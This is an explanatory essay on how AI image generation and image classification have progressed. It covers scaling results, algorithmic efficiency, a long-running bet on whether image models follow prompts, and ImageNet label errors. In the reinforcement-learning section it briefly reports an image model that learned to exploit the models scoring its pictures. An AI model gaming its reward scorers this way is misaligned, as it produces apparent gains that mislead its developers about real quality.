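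Until 2022, nearly all diffusion models used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a Transformer that cuts a compressed version of the picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. Their design, the diffusion transformer, became the basis of most later open models.

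A language model can also produce the picture itself. In the simplest version, Google's Parti (2022), a Transformer reads the prompt and predicts 1,024 visual tokens one after another from a vocabulary of 8,192, and a decoder turns them into pixels. A multimodal language model, which handles words and pictures together, can also use its general knowledge and the rest of a conversation. OpenAI and Google disclose little about how they build their current systems, but *Boogu-Image-0.1* attributes the systems' strength to several components working together rather than to a single model.

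### Larger models with the same method

Parti is also the clearest test of model size. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained four sizes of the model on the same data with the same visual tokens. Each version generated 16 images per prompt, and the same program picked the best one. The table gives their FID scores (lower is better).

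| Parameters | Growth in size | FID on MS-COCO | Fall in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | – | 14.10 | – |
| 750 million | 2.1 times | 10.71 | 24% |
| 3 billion | 4 times | 8.10 | 24% |
| 20 billion | 6.7 times | 7.23 | 11% |

The largest increase in size brought the smallest gain. The measure may explain part of this slowdown, since even real photographs drawn at random from the MS-COCO training set have an FID of 2.47. But the slowdown remains after subtracting that figure from each score, with the remainder falling by 29, 32 and then 15 per cent.

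People noticed more of a difference than the last row suggests. Five raters compared the two largest versions on each of about 1,600 harder prompts. The majority thought the 20-billion-parameter version matched the prompt better in 62.7 per cent of cases and looked more realistic in 56.8 per cent. Its advantage was greatest on prompts involving writing, unusual perspectives and imaginary scenes. In one set of examples, only the largest version wrote "Welcome Friends!" correctly on a sign. Much of the improvement from the extra compute was therefore in abilities that FID does not measure.

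Peebles and Xie separated the effect of compute from that of parameter count. They trained 12 diffusion transformers, in four sizes and with three patch sizes, to generate images of a given category. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of tokens and at least quadruples the computation, but hardly changes the parameter count. FID improved both when they enlarged the network and when they shrank the patches. A model can therefore gain from more computation per image even without more parameters.

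Published scaling laws extend this result, though their predictions can be less accurate than they look. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), Tencent's report on its video generator, fitted a power law to seven image models of 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters and used it to choose the size of a larger model. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) extrapolated a law to an image model with 1.07 billion parameters and predicted a loss of 0.6414. The actual loss was 0.6340, so the prediction was 1.2 per cent too high. But the lowest loss the law allowed was 0.6183, and the gap between the model's loss and that floor was about a third smaller than predicted.

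Loss is also a poor stand-in for the quality of pictures. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) fitted the law

loss = 0.3675*C^(-0.014) + 0.015

where C is training compute. On this formula, ten times the compute removes only 3 per cent of the reducible loss. Anyone who watched the loss alone would conclude that diffusion models had almost stopped improving.

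Chickering and colleagues measured both the loss and the pictures generated by models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, trained with about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. FID and three other measures of the pictures all followed power laws with a floor. A floor above zero is expected because two sets of real pictures never match exactly. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) found an FID of 5.33 between two separate sets of 8,192 real photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

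The same study shows that understanding scaling better can save compute. Chickering and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute, training works best with about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual ratio for language models. Training a small model on twice that amount of data raised the loss by less than 0.5 per cent, while too little data did serious damage. In 2024, Liang and colleagues had recommended increasing model size faster than the amount of data. According to Chickering and colleagues, this leads developers to undertrain their largest models.

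These laws cover budgets that are small by commercial standards. Parti was trained on batches of 8,192 pictures for 450,000 steps, or about 3.8 trillion image tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training its 20 billion parameters would have taken about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, some 45 times the compute of the largest run in *Abra*. Diffusion models may well keep following the same power laws at that scale, but no published experiment has tested this.

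### Better results from similar compute

Small design choices can matter as much as large increases in compute. Peebles and Xie compared ways of telling the network which category to draw. Adding the category as an extra token took 119.4 billion operations per pass through the network. Using the category to rescale the network's internal values, with each layer initially passing its input through unchanged, took 118.6 billion and cut FID almost in half after the same number of training steps. A third method took 137.6 billion operations and did worse than rescaling. In Parti, halving FID had required 57 times as many parameters, though the comparison is rough because the two projects used different pictures and kinds of model.

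Progress of this kind continued after 2022. *DiffiT* (2023) lists four models that each need 114 to 121 billion operations per pass on the same ImageNet task. The original diffusion transformer has an FID of 2.27, and the other three score 2.06, 1.79 and 1.73. The lowest score is 24 per cent below the original's, with no increase in computation per pass, although total training compute may have differed. *U-DiTs* (2024) brought back the U shape with Transformer blocks and reported large improvements over plain diffusion transformers with fewer operations.

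Imagen's best-known experiment compared enlarging the text encoder with enlarging the image network. Saharia and colleagues attached encoders of different sizes to the same 300-million-parameter image network, and separately enlarged that network to 2 billion parameters. They compared the models over a range of guidance weights so that no model would win merely because one setting suited it. Enlarging the encoder improved both realism and the match with the prompt considerably more than enlarging the image network did. They reported these results as curves rather than as a single ratio.

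The kind of text encoder also mattered, but only on difficult prompts. T5-XXL and CLIP's encoder performed about equally on MS-COCO captions. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts, raters preferred the T5-XXL model's pictures in all 11 categories.

Later evidence on encoder size is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that pretraining Parti's text encoder helped only marginally, but they did not freeze it, and its grasp of language deteriorated during training. *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that T5-XXL may be larger than necessary, since image prompts resemble only a small part of its training text. *Boogu-Image-0.1* supports the original finding. With the image network fixed at 1 billion parameters, GenEval scores rose from 0.603 to 0.625 and then 0.648 as the encoder grew from 1.7 to 4 and then 14 billion parameters. None of those models had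 finished training, so only the direction of the trend is informative.

A larger text encoder gets its ability from a compute-heavy training run on text that someone else has already done. It adds little compute to training the image model, because a frozen encoder can process every caption once in advance. Part of what image researchers count as better technique is therefore compute spent on training language models. Rewriting prompts also relies on that compute, and it more than doubled one model's score on GenOlympiad.

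Reinforcement learning is a more recent source of gains, and *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* measured its effect on one base model. The model makes several pictures from the same prompt, and other models trained on human judgements score them. The program subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so scores of 2, 3 and 4 become -1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training then makes pictures like the one that scored 4 more likely and pictures like the one that scored 2 less likely. In the report, the scores covered fidelity to the prompt, beauty and the realism of people.

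The model's arena rating rose from 1115 to 1193, which means it would win about 61 per cent of votes against the earlier version. Ratings improved in all eight categories of prompt, and the rating for editing existing pictures rose by 93 points. For comparison, raters preferred Parti's 20-billion-parameter version to one less than a sixth of its size in 57 to 63 per cent of cases. A majority of five raters decided each case, which exaggerates a preference compared with single votes, so reinforcement learning probably affected voters at least as much as that increase in size did.

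Most of the 78 points probably came from technique. The method uses extra compute, but in a comparable Alibaba project, Z-Image, all the work after pretraining took only 8 per cent of the training time. The result also depended heavily on the details of the method. When the developers applied guidance during both picture generation and training, the pictures became incoherent. Training on all 40 denoising steps also made the pictures worse, because the model soon learned to exploit the scoring models.

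### What training costs show

*Z-Image* (2025) describes an open model with 6 billion parameters, when leading open rivals had 20 to 80 billion. Its training took 314,000 hours on H800 chips, or about $628,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The paper presents this as evidence against what it calls the "scale-at-all-costs" paradigm.

Z-Image produces much better pictures than Stable Diffusion, the open model that made image generation popular in 2022. The ratio of their training costs therefore greatly understates the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Even if the two had cost the same to train, the improvement in technique would still be large.

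Z-Image can be compared with Parti by compute instead of dollars. If each H800 sustained 40 per cent of its peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second, Z-Image used about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is also the estimate for Parti. Either figure could easily be wrong by a third. The two models, made three and a half years apart, therefore used broadly similar amounts of compute, but Parti sometimes misspelled a short greeting, while Z-Image can render long passages in English and Chinese and edit existing pictures. Most of that improvement must come from technique, better data or the use of existing language models. The improvement can't be expressed as an efficiency ratio, because there are no results for both models on the same test.

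The savings from newer techniques can be estimated over a shorter period. *Boogu-Image-0.1*, from July 2026, puts the cost of its base model at about $400,000. Eight months earlier, Z-Image's pretraining had cost $580,000, excluding later refinement. Voters in Boogu's own arena preferred the fast version of Boogu to the fast version of Z-Image, so the newer technique achieved at least as good a result while cutting the cost by a factor of about 1.45. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of roughly 1.75 in a year.

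That estimate is weak because Boogu's figure is a theoretical cost, Boogu's own developers ran the arena, and Z-Image's pretraining also covered image editing. Chip prices may also differ, and neither total includes the cost of training the language models that both systems rely on.

### Did the field run out of tasks?

In late 2025, Haofan Wang, a researcher who works on the design tool Lovart, argued in *The Turning Point in Image Generation* that researchers in the field were running short of tasks. They had spent years building separate add-ons to copy a pose, preserve a face or imitate a style. Google's Nano Banana then brought many of these abilities into one general model. Wang thought most core tasks had largely been solved and another breakthrough as large would be hard to achieve. More data and compute were still steadily improving models, which he thought made progress look increasingly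 like engineering.

Releases since then support only part of this. On the automatic version of Qwen-Image-Bench, Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2 scored between 59.5 and 59.8, which looks like a plateau. GPT-Image-2 then reached 64.7. Its largest gain was in creative generation, where it scored almost nine points more than GPT-Image-1.5. ByteDance's Seedream improved only from 56.8 to 57.2 between versions 4.5 and 5.0.

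GenOlympiad is stronger evidence against a shortage of tasks, since even the best image model fails more than three quarters of its prompts. In 2025, researchers ran short mainly of familiar research problems. Wang himself expected that they would need to define new ones and that models would keep improving.

His claim about scaling is harder to judge. The results in *Abra* agree with it up to 10^22 FLOP, and the best closed models remain well ahead of the open ones. But Z-Image and the reinforcement-learning result show that developers could also make large gains without much more training compute. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Google stayed ahead mainly by scaling, because neither publishes the compute or size of its image models.

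The compute a system spends on each picture is a further complication. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that GPT-Image-2 can take up to 100 times as long as Z-Image's fast version on a very simple prompt. Safety checks account for some of that time, but the system may also be planning the picture, rewriting the prompt or making several attempts. Such steps can improve results without further training. When a language model reasoned about and rewrote the prompts first, Boogu's base model rose from 51.0 to 53.6 on Qwen-Image-Bench.

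Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the rise in professional ratings from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2 came from a larger training run, a better method, a stronger language model or more computation per picture. The same is true of Google's gains between Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro.

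## A three-year bet on whether image generators would follow instructions

In 2022, DALL-E 2 could draw almost any object in almost any style, but it often gave one object's properties to another. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, he got roughly the right shapes and colours in the wrong combinations. He wrote that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and that he expected them to go away after "a few months of future research". A reader who comments as Vitor called this naive. Vitor thought the errors showed that the model had no internal picture of the world, and that truly fixing them would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

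In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reprints the terms they agreed to in June 2022. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. The loser would pay $100, the sum Alexander later claimed. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, put the stake at $3,000, which contradicts the terms.

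The prompts asked for:

- a stained glass picture of a woman in a library, on whose shoulder sits a raven with a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space carrying a fox that has lipstick on
- pixel art of a farmer who stands in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

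The test was lenient because it allowed ten tries per prompt. If every picture had the same chance of being right, Alexander would win about 5 per cent of the time with a model that had a 2 per cent chance per picture, slightly more than half the time at 7 per cent, and almost always at 20 per cent. He therefore needed a model that could occasionally draw such scenes, and Vitor was betting that three years of research would not produce one.

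DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts, but that result may understate its ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson had tested it in April on 14 prompts of their own, also with ten pictures each. Their paper, *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), reported at least one fully correct picture for five of the 14 prompts, though no prompt produced ten correct pictures. A model that passes five prompts in 14 by that standard would fail five in a row about one time in nine.

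### Three years of attempts

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three of the prompts. By his count, Parti had passed two and succeeded on a third only in its 11th picture, one past the limit. Stable Diffusion had passed none. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, partly because the substitution had made that prompt harder. He took the result as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" could bring the missing ability, though he did not claim that Imagen had fully mastered such scenes.

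Many readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked ten of the company's graders to judge each picture. The best picture of the cat won nine of the ten votes. The graders split evenly on the best picture of the llama, because the object on its rear looked more like a globe than a bell. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs were more orange than red. Surge AI also showed workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. The workers did not mention lipstick, a cathedral or a bell on a tail.

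Another 20-person comparison cast doubt on Alexander's reading of the trend. The graders, who didn't know which model had made which pictures, preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on the other two, including the farmer prompt, which Alexander had counted among Imagen's three successes. He accepted the result and agreed to wait.

The table shows the results for each prompt over the three years. The DALL-E 3 figures are the number of correct pictures out of ten.

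| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022, Alexander's verdict | Imagen, September 2022, Surge AI's verdict | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024, unofficial | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | fail | fail | fail | 0 | fail | pass |
| Cat in top hat | fail | pass | pass | 9 | pass | pass |
| Llama with bell | fail | pass | split vote | 0 | pass | pass |
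| Fox in lipstick | fail | fail | fail | 0 | fail | pass |
| Farmer with ball | fail | pass | fail | 2 | pass | pass |
| Prompts passed | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

For the test reported in January 2024, Surge AI generated ten pictures per prompt with each of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney and had five graders rate each picture. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures passed. It often merged the astronaut with the fox, or the man with the cat. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right. That 22 per cent rate would have almost guaranteed a win if all the prompts had been equally hard, but DALL-E 3 lost because nine of the 11 were pictures of the cat.

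Two of DALL-E 3's fox pictures came close, each with only one of the two required details. Surge AI asked specialists in writing image prompts to describe them. The specialists described one as a fox wearing lipstick and floating in front of the astronaut, and the other as the astronaut holding a fox with its tongue out or a cherry in its mouth.

The December 2024 attempt with Google's Imagen 3 might have been enough to win. Alexander graded another user's pictures himself and passed three prompts, but he rejected the raven picture because it was not stained glass and the fox picture because the fox still had no lipstick. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

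On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT. Alexander reported that all five pictures were correct on the first try. Gwern accepted the basketball as red, because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and agreed that Alexander had won.

The win is only weak evidence that scaling was enough. The bet's terms allowed any kind of model, and OpenAI has not published how much training compute GPT-4o used. The method also changed, from diffusion in DALL-E 3 to autoregressive generation in GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card. A stronger language model may explain much of the improvement, as Alexander had expected, but GPT-4o was far more than a slight improvement on DALL-E 2's language component.

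### Does passing five prompts show a general ability?

Alexander opened his 2025 essay by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", meaning that it would correctly build a whole out of specified parts. The next day, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the result showed mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures made for that purpose. Even without such training, many different mechanisms can produce the same few correct pictures, and some of those mechanisms would fail on other prompts.

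Marcus also found new failures within an hour. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered Alexander a new bet.

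Alexander's essay had already addressed part of this objection. He reported that GPT-4o failed his own longer prompt, which combined the fox, the lipstick, the basketball, the raven and the key with a newspaper headline about the bet. He compared the model to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't remember all of it. He conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because the model has the prompt in front of it throughout. In his view, understanding is just pattern-matching that goes deep enough. He expected future models to handle longer prompts by planning a picture, drawing part of it and checking the prompt again before continuing.

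Alexander and Marcus could both be right about the pictures. As with GenEval 2, small chances of error in each detail add up, so a model that usually gets short prompts right can still fail most long ones. This fits Alexander's view that the remaining gap is one of degree, and it supports Marcus's complaint that success on five short prompts does not show mastery.

Marcus's suspicion about training on the published prompts is harder to check, but one of his own tests is evidence against it. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt closely resembles the one about the farmer but was not part of the bet.

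Davis's repeated tests are more informative. They use 17 prompts about unusual parts of objects and animals, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin with no bridge. Davis wrote ten of them in 2022, Marcus wrote the other seven, and none comes from the bet. *Don't Ride This Bike!* (Marcus and Davis, 2024) reports that DALL-E 2 drew only one of the 17 correctly in 2022, and got that one right in only two of four pictures.

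Davis repeated the prompts in November 2024 with ChatGPT, which then used DALL-E 3 to generate images. He allowed three attempts at each prompt and explained what was wrong after a failure. Marcus and Davis reported 13 complete failures, but Davis later reported 11. In his notes on individual prompts in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2024), Davis marked five as correct, which would leave 12. On any of these counts, the improvement in two years was small, even with feedback.

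Eight months later, in a second rerun under the same title, Davis (2025) gave the 17 prompts to ChatGPT-4o under the same rules and recorded only four failures. Eleven of the 13 successes came on the first attempt. The successes included the rabbit with four ears and the violin without a bridge.

These results fit poorly with the idea that publicity alone explains success. Most of the prompts had been online for two years when DALL-E 3 failed them. OpenAI could have trained on them in the following months, but a generally better image model is a simpler explanation for progress on both Davis's prompts and the bet's. But the sample is small, and the people who wrote the prompts also judged the pictures.

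The failures in 2025 still support Marcus's claim that counterexamples were easy to find. GPT-4o gave an aeroplane both its own wings and an eagle's, and drew a full coffee cup with holes that should have let the coffee out. It could not show both pedals of a bicycle, or remove the wheels while leaving a proper chain. It also failed a new prompt that Davis added, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned. Most of these errors concern how objects are built or behave, which the bet barely tested. Davis lists no later rerun in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, but image models still failed most GenOlympiad prompts in 2026.

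### The forecasts and the outcome

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also tried to predict when Alexander would win. The site's question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened on 22 December 2022 and required a result that satisfied Chen. It closed on 31 December 2023 and resolved No. The page shows 85 forecasters and a community forecast of 90 per cent, with a range of 86 to 91.

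Metaculus gives no date for the 90 per cent. The site normally displays the last forecast before a question closed, so the figure probably dates from the end of 2023. If so, DALL-E 3 was already out, and the forecasters' main mistake was about how strictly Chen would grade its pictures. Alexander gives 62 per cent for users of prediction markets, which may come from another site or date. Neither figure proves that forecasters were overconfident in general. Events given a 90 per cent chance should fail to happen one time in ten, and DALL-E 3 fell only one prompt short.

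Alexander met the three-year deadline comfortably, with five successes where he needed three. But he had originally expected the problem to go away in a few months, and his September 2022 announcement came more than two and a half years before the official win and more than two years before even the unofficial result with Imagen 3.

His three-month victory also gave a false impression of speed. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet began, and the three months were how long it took Alexander, an outsider, to get someone to run his prompts on it. He pointed this out himself, though he treated it as further evidence that progress was faster than expected.

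The graded scores would also have been a poor guide to the date. DALL-E 2, announced in April 2022, passed no prompts, and Imagen, announced a month later, passed one. A straight line through those two points reaches three passes in July 2022. A version of DALL-E 3 released in October 2023 passed two, and a line through Imagen and DALL-E 3 reaches three in March 2025. The two forecasts differ by almost three years. The later one is close to the actual date, but partly by luck, because the score did not rise steadily and the next model Gwern judged passed all five.

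Sceptics misjudged the slow progress before this jump. In December 2024, Marcus and Davis saw only slight improvement since 2022 and suggested that linking language to vision reliably might require "altogether new approaches". Seven months later, ChatGPT could handle most of the prompts behind their assessment. They had set no date, and GPT-4o did use a different method from DALL-E 3, but the method was not altogether new, since Google's Parti had also generated images autoregressively in 2022.

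## Image classification after 2012

Image classification has a longer and more uniform record than Alexander's bet, which used five prompts and one judge, because research teams entered the same contest every year from 2010 to 2017. The contest drew on ImageNet, which contains more than 14 million photographs that online workers had sorted into categories. The organisers picked 1,000 categories, such as "strawberry" or "red fox", and released about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. From 2012 on, they tested every program on the same 100,000 other photographs and kept the labels secret.

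Each photograph has only one label, although one labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple. The organisers therefore let a program give five answers per photograph and counted a mistake only if none of them matched the label. The percentage of mistakes is called the top-5 error. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the results up to 2014. *ILSVRC2017 overview* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts all eight years in rounded figures, which agree with the more exact ones that the later winners published.

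| Year | Entries | Winning top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall relative to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 15 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 29 | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 81 | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 123 | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 172 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

Many accounts give the 2012 error as 15.3 per cent, but that figure comes from an entry that the same team also trained on extra pictures. The table covers only programs trained on the contest's own data. The test set was so large that chance explains little of the change in error. Russakovsky and colleagues put the 2014 winner's error between 6.40 and 6.92 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, so even the small gains of the last two years are real.

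The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the 2015 winner, ResNet, was the first to beat the human error rate of about 5 per cent, a result that people sometimes call superhuman. The human figure comes from a single person, who practised on 500 pictures and then got 5.1 per cent of 1,500 wrong. A second person, who practised on 100, got 12 per cent wrong. More than a third of the first person's mistakes came from confusing similar animals (the contest had over 120 kinds of dog), and about a quarter came from not realising that a category was on the list.

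### What AlexNet changed

The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 first described each photograph with formulas that people had designed to pick out local patterns. Only the last step, a fairly simple classifier, learned from the labels. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, learned every step. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes it as a network with 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, which are set by training, across the picture. Each filter responds to one pattern, and the next layer detects patterns among those responses.

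This type of network was already well known, but three of its pioneers, quoted in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), recalled that most researchers in the field had "largely forsaken" it before the 2012 contest. AlexNet was the only deep-learning entry that year. Graphics processors, which carry out many simple calculations at once, made it practical to train a network of that size, and ImageNet supplied enough examples. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet's, had only about 20,000 pictures in 20 categories in 2010. AlexNet's developers also added new techniques, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part.

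The runner-up in 2012 used the older approach and had an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had changed some of the categories since then, so this is only weak evidence that the older methods were stalling. A cleaner comparison uses the 2010 contest's pictures, on which AlexNet's error was below 19 per cent and that year's winner's was 28.2 per cent. By 2014, almost every team used convolutional networks.

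### Points and halvings

From 2012 to 2015, the winning error fell by 4.3 points a year. Over the next two years it fell by 0.7 points a year, less than a sixth as fast. (Starting from 15.3 per cent gives 3.9 points a year and a sixfold slowdown.) But after 2015 the error could fall by only another 3.57 points. Even if a team had entered a perfect classifier in 2017, the error would have fallen by 1.8 points a year, less than half the earlier rate.

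Counting how many times the error halved avoids this problem. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new one. Between 2012 and 2015 the error shrank by a factor of 4.6, or 2.2 halvings, which is 0.73 a year. Between 2015 and 2017 it shrank by a factor of 1.59, or 0.67 halvings, which is 0.33 a year. Measured this way, progress slowed by a factor of about two. AlexNet's year had by far the largest drop in percentage points, but the largest proportional drops came two and three years later.

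Faulty labels could explain some or all of the remaining slowdown. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the mistakes that the person and GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, made on the 1,500 pictures. They found five pictures with a wrong label. They attributed another 12 of the person's mistakes and 24 of GoogLeNet's to pictures that showed several of the contest's objects. Wrong and ambiguous labels therefore caused mistakes on 1.1 per cent of pictures for the person and 1.9 per cent for GoogLeNet. If 1.1 points of the top-5 error could not be removed, the rest halved 0.88 times a year before 2015 and 0.55 times a year afterwards. If 1.8 points could not be removed, the slowdown disappears. Both figures are uncertain, because a better classifier can learn to guess which object the annotators chose.

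The contest's object-detection task is more informative, because its scores stayed far from the maximum. Programs had to find every object from 200 categories and draw a box around each. The winning score, out of 100, was 23 in 2013, 62 in 2015 and 73 in 2017. The distance to 100 halved in the first two years and shrank by only 29 per cent in the next two. Extra training data from 2014 on helped the early gains, but Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that it added only a few points. The contest drew more entries in 2016 than in any other year, so a loss of interest does not explain that year's weak results. Progress probably did slow after 2015, though two years is a short time to judge by.

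### Checking the labels

Since the contest ended, researchers have mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which allows only one answer per picture, on a separate set of 50,000 pictures with public labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues asked whether gains on this measure still meant better recognition. They used six varied models to suggest labels for every picture. They kept the original label where all six models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged whether each suggested object was present. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

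| | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| Noisy Student (2019) | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

Accuracy rose by 21.9 points on both sets of labels between AlexNet and ResNet-152. Between ResNet-152 and Noisy Student, it rose by 10.1 points on the original labels but only 5.8 on the new ones. Beyer and colleagues found that an extra point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 extra points on the new labels among the weaker half of their models, and 0.51 among the stronger half.

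The slowdown after 2015 looks worse on the new labels than on the original ones, so a ceiling alone does not explain it. On the new labels, the error fell by 59 per cent in the three years to 2015 and by 38 per cent in the following four. On the original labels, it fell by 50 per cent and 47 per cent over the same periods.

Some of the later progress came from models learning the annotators' habits. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are separate categories. A program that picked one of the correct answers at random would match the original label 29.9 per cent of the time, while Noisy Student matched it 71.1 per cent of the time. Some of the progress was still real, because people who reviewed the models' supposed mistakes found that stronger models made fewer clear errors.

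Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. The five bad labels in 1,500 pictures are a minimum, since Russakovsky and colleagues looked only at pictures that the person or GoogLeNet had got wrong with five guesses. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 public pictures, and judged about 12 per cent of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8 per cent of pictures that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label, while four earlier studies had put that proportion between 11 and 22 per cent. The proportion depends on how hard annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, and later only for objects that stand out at first sight.

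Their results also show how much a modern classifier reproduces the labelling errors. Among the 48,114 pictures with at least one valid category, the original label is right for 91.4 per cent. EVA-02, the best model they tested, gives a wrong answer for about 3 per cent of these correctly labelled pictures, yet it matches the original label on 91.3 per cent of all 48,114. It can reach that score only by repeating at least 1,300 of the roughly 4,150 wrong labels, which it presumably learned from training pictures with the same kinds of error. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, matches the original labels on only 72.5 per cent of the pictures, and its score rises by five percentage points with the new labels.

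### New photographs

Researchers had another reason to distrust the late gains. They had compared models on the same public pictures for years, so they might have kept designs that happened to suit those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by collecting new pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. If the suspicion were right, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on them.

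All the models were less accurate on the new pictures, by about 12 per cent, but newer models lost less than older ones. The ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old pictures came with more than a point on the new ones. The gains may have been larger on the new pictures because models had more room to improve there. Beyer and colleagues cite a later finding that the drop came from an unintended statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues selected the new pictures.

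The late gains therefore carried over to photographs that no developer had seen. This doesn't contradict the relabelling results, because Recht and colleagues copied the whole original procedure, including the labelling method. Volkov and colleagues point out that the new set has the same structural problems at a similar rate. A model that has learned which of several objects in a photograph an annotator tends to name will score higher on both sets.

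### Compute and technique

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much compute later network designs needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy when trained from scratch. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so algorithmic efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. The 44-fold reduction is the product of the reductions in passes through the training data and in operations per pass. It also depends on how efficiently the original team trained AlexNet. If they had stopped after 62 passes, the reduction would have been 30-fold.

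This measurement is direct, but it uses an easy accuracy target. It does not show how much compute newer designs saved at 2019 levels of accuracy, which AlexNet's design might not have reached on any realistic budget. It also does not show how much of the improvement in accuracy came from larger training runs.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model based on scaling laws to divide the progress on ImageNet between compute, data and algorithms. They assigned the shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. Suppose an old technique reaches 60 per cent accuracy with a little compute and 70 with a lot, while a new technique reaches 66 and 80. If compute increases first, it gets credit for 10 points and technique for 10. If the technique changes first, technique gets 6 and compute 14. The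 Shapley value is the average over both orders, 12 points for compute and 8 for technique.

Erdil and Besiroglu used this method and found that better algorithms had contributed about as much as extra compute. Most of the new techniques reduced the need for compute rather than data. They estimate that the compute required for a given result halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 25 months. At nine months per halving, the compute required falls by a factor of about 650 over seven years. The factor is about two million at 4 months per halving and about ten at 25 months.

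Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well inside that range, so the two estimates are compatible. Their central figures may differ because savings can grow with the difficulty of the target, as Gundlach and colleagues found for language models, but the range is too wide to tell.

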